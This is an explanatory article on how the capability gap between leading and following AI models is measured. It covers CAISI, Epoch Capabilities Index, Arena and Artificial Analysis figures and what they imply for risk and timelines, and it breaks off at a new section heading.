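# Narrowing Gaps Between AI Systems as Evidence About Risk and Timelines

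## Leading and following AI systems, and why people watch the distance between them

At any time, a few AI systems can do more than the rest, and others usually reach that level within months, though how many months is disputed. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the leading American models. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly university survey of the field, reported a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models.

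An eight-month gap suggests a clear lead, while a 2.7% gap suggests almost none, and journalists have reported both conclusions. The Decoder covered the CAISI result under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In September, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), cited the Stanford institute among those who see China erasing the American lead. Both figures can be right, because one measures time and the other measures a difference in scores on a different test. It matters which figure people remember, because many treat the distance between leading and following systems as a sign of how soon much more powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous its arrival will be.

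### The vocabulary

The systems discussed here are general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of task, from translation to writing software. Each model contains a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

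Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates about 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but marks the figure as speculative. It estimates 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model in CAISI's test. CAISI found the two models about equally capable, so if the estimates are right, DeepSeek's later model reached that level with roughly a seventh of the calculation. Developing a leading model from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They add that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from letting models calculate for longer when they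 answer. Training compute is therefore a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it once was.

Evaluators mostly use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Because any one benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, some groups combine many into a capability index. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which models tend to do better on tests than in real work, partly because some models' training data included the test questions.

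The frontier is the highest capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. A frontier model is one at or near that level, and how near it must be is a matter of convention. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, uses a generous rule for its own membership, accepting any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. By that rule, a model eight months behind the leaders would normally still be a frontier model. The rule suits an association seeking members, but measuring a gap requires the strict sense, in which only the leader is at the frontier. The public frontier is the highest capability among released systems.

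A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Such a model is called closed, and the public reaches most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way. The company can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Several Chinese companies do this with their best models, and OpenAI and Google have done it with less capable ones. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the training data or training process.

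Closed and open-weight models differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and people with enough skill and hardware can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Tse and colleagues openly acknowledge all this, although their framework comes partly from Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and has a strong interest in releasing more of them.

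Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the method works on closed models too. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 examples from leading models were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. They also note that distillation can spread existing capabilities but cannot directly advance the frontier, because it requires an existing teacher. How much Chinese companies owe to distillation is disputed. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of sending their models large numbers of queries in order to copy their reasoning, and Beijing calls the accusation baseless.

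A timeline in this literature is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Someone might give a 20% chance that AI able to do any office job will exist by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by 2033, and a 10% chance that it never will. People with "short timelines" put most of the probability on the next few years. Timelines also depend on the stated level of AI, so two people with identical expectations about the technology will give different timelines if one means AI that can replace programmers and the other means AI that beats every expert at everything.

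### Four gaps that go by one name

"The gap" can mean the distance between closed and open-weight models, between American and Chinese models, between the leading company and the next, or between companies' released and unreleased models. These meanings are easy to confuse because the same few models appear in several of the comparisons.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter rule for when a follower has caught up. The lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. People who worry about misuse watch this gap most closely because it is roughly the time it takes for a capability to spread from a system that someone controls to one that nobody controls.

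Governments tend to care more about the distance between the United States and China than about the distance between open-weight models and the leading ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In 2026 the two comparisons look alike because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. As recently as August 2024, the open-weight model closest to the leaders on the Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between models' answers, was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta. China's best model is also not always open-weight. In Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026, the top Chinese model scored slightly above the top open-weight model. A policy aimed at one group will therefore miss part of the other. A ban on Chinese models would not affect American open-weight models, and a rule about open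 weights would not cover Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which customers can reach only through an interface that Alibaba controls.

Competition between individual companies is a separate matter, and the companies at the top are mostly American. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were almost level on the Arena in March 2026. Their rivalry could close the gap between first and second place while China stayed as far behind as before. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The worry here is whether the leading company has any time to test its model before a rival overtakes it.

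All of these figures leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Leading laboratories hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models may be too low. There is little evidence on how far ahead the unreleased models are. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives one person's guess, based on the longest tasks that models complete four times out of five. For the best public models of the time, these were tasks that take a person a bit over an hour, and for the best internal models, probably a bit under two hours. Followers may also have unreleased models, so the true gap between an American laboratory and a Chinese one could in principle be smaller or larger than the public gap.

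### From a gap to a decision

People who use these measurements reason in steps that they seldom spell out. Someone measures a gap, and someone reads a trend from several such measurements and treats it as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Then a government restricts a technology, a funder moves money, or a researcher chooses a project that will produce results in two years over one that needs ten. A mistake at any step carries through to the decision.

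Test results may understate how far a follower is behind. A developer can train its model towards well-known public benchmarks, and the model will then do worse on a held-out test, whose questions developers have not seen. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American leaders on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included some non-public tests. CAISI's method also has critics. The newsletter Interconnects AI objects that the choice of a few benchmarks strongly affects the result, and that CAISI and Epoch AI both run models in simple standard set-ups, although developers now train them to work inside richer software. The gap may also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months overall, six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

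The choice of starting date can determine whether the gap between AI systems appears to be narrowing or widening. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 15.2% in May 2023, 0.5% in August 2024 and 3.4% in March 2026, so the gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023 but widened since 2024. A single ranking can also mislead, because rankings can change within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and, as ABC News reported, ninth by mid-September.

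Whether a gap appears to widen also depends on whether it is measured in months or in index points. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. If a follower stayed exactly six months behind, its gap in points would more than double, from 3 at the slower pace to 7 at the faster one.

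A more basic problem with inferring arrival dates from a gap is that it can shrink either because the follower speeds up or because the leader slows down. Suppose the leader scores 160 on some index and the follower 150, and a year later the gap is only 5 points. The leader might have risen to 162 and the follower to 157, or the leader to 174 and the follower to 169. The gap narrows by the same amount in both cases, but the first suggests that advanced AI is some way off and the second that it is coming quickly. If the follower has been distilling the leader's models, its progress is even weaker evidence, since it may only reflect how fast others can copy. Perhaps a close follower pushes the leader to move faster, in which case a narrow gap would bring the date forward, but the size of the gap cannot establish that companies behave this way.

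The same trend can also be used to infer danger, and for some dangers that inference is more direct. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, the institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. This seems right, though it assumes that defenders would have used the extra months and that attackers can run the models. Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models still require so much hardware and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. For other dangers, it is unclear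 whether a narrower gap raises or lowers the risk. Someone who mainly fears that one company or country will gain overwhelming power should find a narrow gap reassuring.

People are already acting on their estimates of the gap. By July 2026 President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, DW reported. An action based on a sound estimate can still fail if it addresses the wrong pair of systems. Blocking Chinese models in the United States, for example, would do nothing about copies of their weights elsewhere. When the estimate is wrong, the harm depends on the direction of the error. A funder who wrongly expects advanced AI within two years may drop slow work, such as training new researchers, that would have been useful by the time it arrived, while one who wrongly expects it in twenty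 years may have nothing ready when it comes. Some of these mistakes can be corrected, but a government that permits the release of a model's weights because it believes the dangerous systems are decades away can't undo the release if it changes its mind, because other people will already have copies.

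## How a capability gap is measured

CAISI's eight-month gap and Stanford's 2.7% gap both come from giving a set of models a set of tests and reducing each model's results to one number. The gap is then either the difference between two models' scores or the time since the leader had the follower's current score. The choice of number can change the gap severalfold. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed it about a month and a half behind the American frontier on one popular index and about five months behind on another.

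### Item response theory

Average test scores are an unreliable way to compare models that have taken different tests, since 60% on hard questions may take more ability than 90% on easy ones. Examiners face the same problem with students who sit different exams. One solution, item response theory, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

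CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If capability and difficulty are equal, x is zero and the model has a 50% chance. The further capability exceeds difficulty, the closer the chance gets to 100%. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI looks for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

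The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this model the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in capability multiplies them by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports capability in points, scaled as in chess Elo ratings so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, and that 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 99% of the time on an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 90% of the time. The same lead produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second, so models of unequal capability score similarly on tests that have become easy for all of them.

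The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks and adds one more quantity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term α_b (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point increase in ECI therefore raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. CAISI's one-parameter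 model has no slope term and treats every task as equally good at telling models apart. CAISI says it chose that version because it is simple and predicts results well.

A model can get an ECI score without being tested on every benchmark in the index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks, which are linked by models tested on several of them. If the same models score lower on one benchmark than on another, that benchmark is harder, and a good score on it counts for more. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same framework to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations. Neither would be possible with a single benchmark, because most benchmarks become too easy for new models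 within a few years.

ECI scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen 30 and 50. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so results for new models can change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it.

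Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability at many kinds of task. That is often a fair approximation, but a specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate figures for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the difficulty and slope that the full index assigns to each benchmark and re-estimates the models' capability using only the benchmarks chosen for that field. The lag can also differ by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber capabilities. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and a little over four months in cyber.

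### Hand-set weights and popular votes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is simpler. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes it as a composite of about ten evaluations and the benchmark people cite most often when they discuss the gap between open and closed models. The company decides how much each evaluation counts. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total, and that the index doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is or how well it separates models. scaling01 still thinks the rankings match users' experience well, and so considers the index a reasonable measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability.

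This is the index on which Kimi K3 was a month and a half behind. It scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, level with American models from February and March. The two indexes usually agree much more closely. scaling01 had first fitted a formula for converting one into the other, and the formula predicted an ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3. The preliminary score is nearly three points lower, which is well within the formula's margin of error. But the frontier has lately risen by about 14 ECI points a year, so three points amount to more than two months.

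ECI and CAISI's method depend less on hand-set weights, but both still require someone to judge which benchmarks to include. CAISI also chose to weight its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, rather than derive those weights from the data. Lambert adds that the skills people care about shift every 12 to 18 months, from chat and simple mathematics after ChatGPT to complex coding today. Any fixed set of tests will gradually become less representative of what people use the models for. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which had superb benchmark results but which few people chose for the agent work that now dominates practical use.

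The Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, has no answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, treats Elo ratings and the closely related Bradley–Terry model as paired-comparison systems, separate from item response theory. Both approaches calculate a probability by passing a difference through an S-shaped curve, but paired-comparison systems compare a model with a rival instead of with a task's difficulty. An Arena score therefore measures how often people prefer a model to its competitors, and two models that give equally pleasing answers to ordinary questions will score alike even if only one can do something very hard. Epoch AI leaves such rankings out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

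### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests, PortBench and a semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

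| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
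| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Capability in points | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but still scored 199 points lower overall. Most of the difference comes from three tests that CAISI's rule weights heavily, which are CTF-Archive-Diamond (the cyber challenges), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test of their domain in the table, while three mathematics tests, on which the models barely differ, share one domain. On these nine benchmarks alone, the rule gives half the total weight to the three tests on which DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from only part of the test.

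GPT-5.5 does not have exactly 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success in any row of the table. On PortBench, for instance, it scores 78% to DeepSeek's 44%, an odds ratio of about 4.5. This is at least partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, so their average scores are closer together than their chances of success on a typical task of medium difficulty.

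CAISI converted the score gap into months by finding the American model that performed most like DeepSeek's. That was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI also plotted the best American and Chinese models over time, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a straight line to each country's frontier. The American line was roughly eight months ahead.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro lagged by two months because it scored about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March 2026. The two estimates of the lag differ by six months because they use different tests. DeepSeek need not have misreported any score, and CAISI reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result when it ran that test itself. Moonshot's list of benchmarks for Kimi K3 raises similar doubts. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested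 cyber skills or work on very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35.

CAISI's figure has its own weakness because outsiders cannot run PortBench and have to trust a government body that compares American products with Chinese ones. The Decoder remarked that the centre probably has a political agenda. CAISI says that it committed to its overall suite of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. That rules out running many tests and publishing only the unflattering ones, but the suite could still have happened to suit American models from the beginning.

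Publishing a test lets critics check it, but it also lets developers train for it. Other evidence suggests that the pattern CAISI found is not just a result of keeping tests secret. The cyber benchmark on which DeepSeek did badly is public, according to CAISI's July assessment, and ARC-AGI-2 comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. Epoch AI also reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks developers of open-weight models may be tuning them harder to the public ones. Lambert, who considers the Chinese models "genuinely strong", names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. The gap in general capability is probably closer to eight months than to two, though an equally defensible weighting of the same results could change that estimate.

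The measured gap also depends on the test conditions. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget of text. When it tested GLM-5.2 in July, it used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. It also added a new cyber test, ExploitBench, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which Chinese models do badly. Leaving out ARC-AGI-2 may explain part of the fall in the gap from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2.

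### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be right

Stanford's figure comes from the Arena. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, 2.7% more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. That is a lead of about 40 points. If Arena points follow the chess convention, people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons that produce a winner. The percentage difference in points is a poor way to express this modest but real advantage.

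The percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Only differences between Arena scores affect the predicted votes, so the Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing the predictions. The same 40-point lead would then be 1.6%, or nearly 9% if the Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead. CAISI's scale has the same property. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 58% of DeepSeek's score, a figure that CAISI sensibly does not report. Percentage gaps are therefore not comparable between scales of this kind, and 2.7% does not mean that Chinese models can do 97% of what American ones can.

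Apart from the percentages, the two institutions measured different things. Arena voters mostly compare answers to questions they chose themselves, and the best models of both countries do well on many of these. CAISI's tasks have right answers, and several are so hard that most models fail them. The institutions also compared different pairs of models, a month or two apart. Converting a score gap into time requires a history of the leader's scores. Forty points on the Arena could represent three months of progress or a year, depending on how fast the top scores have been rising. So it can be true both that users would barely notice the difference between the two countries' best chatbots and that China's best model on hard technical work performs like an American model from the previous summer.

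### Score gap, lag and catch-up time

The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. People easily confuse it with the score gap and the catch-up time. The score gap is how many points the leader is ahead of the follower on a given date. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the present frontier.

The lag depends on the leader's past progress and the catch-up time on the follower's future progress, so they are equal only in special cases. If progress is steady, each is the score gap divided by the corresponding rate of progress. For example, if the gap is 8 ECI points and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, the lag is about seven months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year from now on, it will need nearly ten months to reach the leader's current score. Newspaper reports that China is "seven months behind" usually give the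 lag, but readers may take them to mean that China will have today's best American capabilities in seven months. That is a forecast, and it depends on China's future chips, money and ideas.

scaling01's figures for Kimi K3 show how far apart the two can be. By fitted trends, the lag in July 2026 was about six months. The strongest American model was then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI of 161, and if Chinese models continued on their trend they would reach that level in March 2027. scaling01 counts this as a forward gap of 11 months because it starts the clock at the American model's launch in April. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the wait is a little under eight. The uncertainty on the crossing date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, which is wide for a projection of less than a year.

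The lag is hard to measure because companies release models weeks or months apart, so the frontier rises in steps and the follower's score almost never equals that of an earlier leader. scaling01 lists three ways around this. One is to count from the first frontier model that scored higher than the follower, which understates the lag because the frontier had already passed the follower's level by then. Another is to count from the last frontier model that scored lower, which overstates the lag because the frontier had not yet reached that level. The third is to fit a smooth line to each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

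scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they are symmetric and show whether the gap is growing. They also describe a group's general progress and can miss what a particular model has done. For Kimi K3 on the ECI, the models above and below gave 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the lines gave 6.1, outside the range altogether. Either Kimi K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its date or the Chinese trend had started to steepen, and a single release cannot settle which.

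The measured gap also depends on which date is used for each model. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had had access to a version since 24 February. Analysts generally use public release dates because most models have no other date available. A company that spends six weeks on safety testing before release will therefore seem six weeks slower than it was, and its rivals will seem six weeks closer.

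### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI's table gives it an ECI of 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.45 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6's score is between theirs, so its lag seems to be between 5.0 and 8.4 months. If the frontier had risen linearly between those two dates, it would have passed 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

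The table also lists GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025 with an ECI of 150.21, which is the last frontier model to score below Kimi K2.6. Including it narrows the range to between 5.0 and 6.4 months, and interpolation gives 5.8. GPT-5 Pro scores only a fifth of a point higher than GPT-5, far less than the uncertainty in either score, yet including it lowers the upper estimate by two months. A lag published to the nearest tenth of a month depends on differences this small.

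A new release can also affect the score gap and the lag differently. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, and the score gap grew to nearly 8 points, while the lag grew by only three days.

The uncertainty in the scores themselves is much larger. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. With other models' scores held fixed, the bottom of that range would put the model about ten months behind and the top would put it ahead of every model then available. The gap is less uncertain than this range suggests, because the errors in different models' scores are related. If Epoch AI's data overstate one strong model's score, they probably also overstate the scores of others that took the same tests, so the distance between the models changes less than their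 individual scores do.

Epoch AI allows for this when it calculates its average. It draws a random sample from all its benchmark results, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the index. It repeats this many times, each time comparing the open-weight model's new score with the new scores of past leaders. If the open-weight model beats a past leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

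The lag on a given day is then the time since the frontier model was last one that the best open-weight model had plausibly matched. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its six-month figure comes from a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the past leader's. The 5% rule favours followers, because a model that beats a rival in only one sample out of 20 is probably the weaker of the two. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best guess.

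Daily averaging also accounts for the growth of a lag between releases. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6's lag runs from the last day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, so it was about five months on 20 April. By 28 May it had grown to more than six months, because Epoch AI's table still had no better open-weight model. A lag is smallest on the day a follower releases a new model, which is also the day most articles about the gap appear. An average over all days gives a fairer idea of how far behind the best available open-weight model usually is.

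### When the frontier speeds up

A change in the frontier's speed changes the lag in months even if the gap in points stays the same. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of 8 points for early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier would take 16 months to gain 8 points at its older pace of 6 points a year, but it takes about seven months at the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year. If the leader and follower both sped up from the older pace to the newer one, the gap would stay at 8 points while the lag fell by about nine months.

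The lag in months can therefore shrink even when the follower is no closer in capability. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3* about Moonshot's model, which he puts at least four months and probably six behind the closed frontier. That is fewer months than before, he writes, "but the months are denser now." Which unit is better depends on the purpose. Someone who has to patch software before attackers get a new capability needs to know the lag in months. In a contest between the two models, the gap in points matters more, because it determines how often the stronger one succeeds where the weaker one fails.

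## What the measurements show, 2023 to December 2026

In 2024 the usual estimate was that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the gap between two and seven months. Much of the narrowing happened within a few months in the middle of 2024, and the trend since then depends on the measure.

On the ECI, the lag has moved between about three and eight months since mid-2025 without a clear trend, and the gap in points has held at seven or eight. The gap on AISI's short cyber tasks has narrowed since 2025. Chinese models have also gained on American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025, although the American lead grew again between late October and early December 2026. Closed models led open-weight ones by more on the Arena in March 2026 than in August 2024.

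The table lists the main estimates by date. They cover different pairs of systems on different scales, so a smaller number further down the table does not by itself mean that a gap narrowed.

| Date or period | Follower and leader | Scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 behind GPT-4 | ECI | 14 |
| 2023 to October 2025, average | Open-weight behind closed | ECI | 3.5 |
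| 2023 to December 2025, average | Chinese behind American | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Models of January to September 2025 | Open-weight behind closed | AISI cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| January to May 2026, average | Open-weight behind closed | ECI | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American | CAISI, overall | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind American | CAISI, overall | 6 |
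| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind closed | AISI cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind American | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind American | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |
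| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |

### Open-weight and closed models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models caught up about 14 months later with DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4 scored 126, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

The lag then almost disappeared. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 128, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Epoch AI rated the two on a par until OpenAI released o1-mini, an early reasoning model, in September.

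The leading models had been improving slowly up to that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and scored only about 4 points higher. The open-weight models of mid-2024 had therefore caught up with a frontier that was hardly moving, which is a reason not to read their success as a sign of rapid progress in AI as a whole. The gap reopened when o1-mini added almost 7 points in under three months.

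In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and 8 points, which it described as slightly larger than before.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The first estimate averages the time open-weight models took to reach each capability level, and the second averages the gap on each day. The first also covers nearly three years, while the second covers only five months.

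The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a more consistent comparison. The table below shows, for five of the strongest open-weight models, the time from the release of the first closed model with a higher ECI to the release of the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
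| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |

These lags go up and down without a trend. Some of the movement comes from tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 of a point below GPT-5, and its lag would have been six months instead of eight if it had scored just above. Even on a generous reading, the later models were no closer to the closed models than Alibaba's Qwen3 was in July 2025. The open-weight developers gained about 6 points in the nine months from Qwen3 to Kimi K2.6, while the closed developers gained about 10 between Grok 4, the best closed model when Qwen3 came out, and GPT-5.4 Pro.

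Most people can't run the largest open-weight models on a computer at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That lag is longer than the one for open-weight models in general, and it is more relevant to what an individual with ordinary equipment can do.

### Chinese and American models

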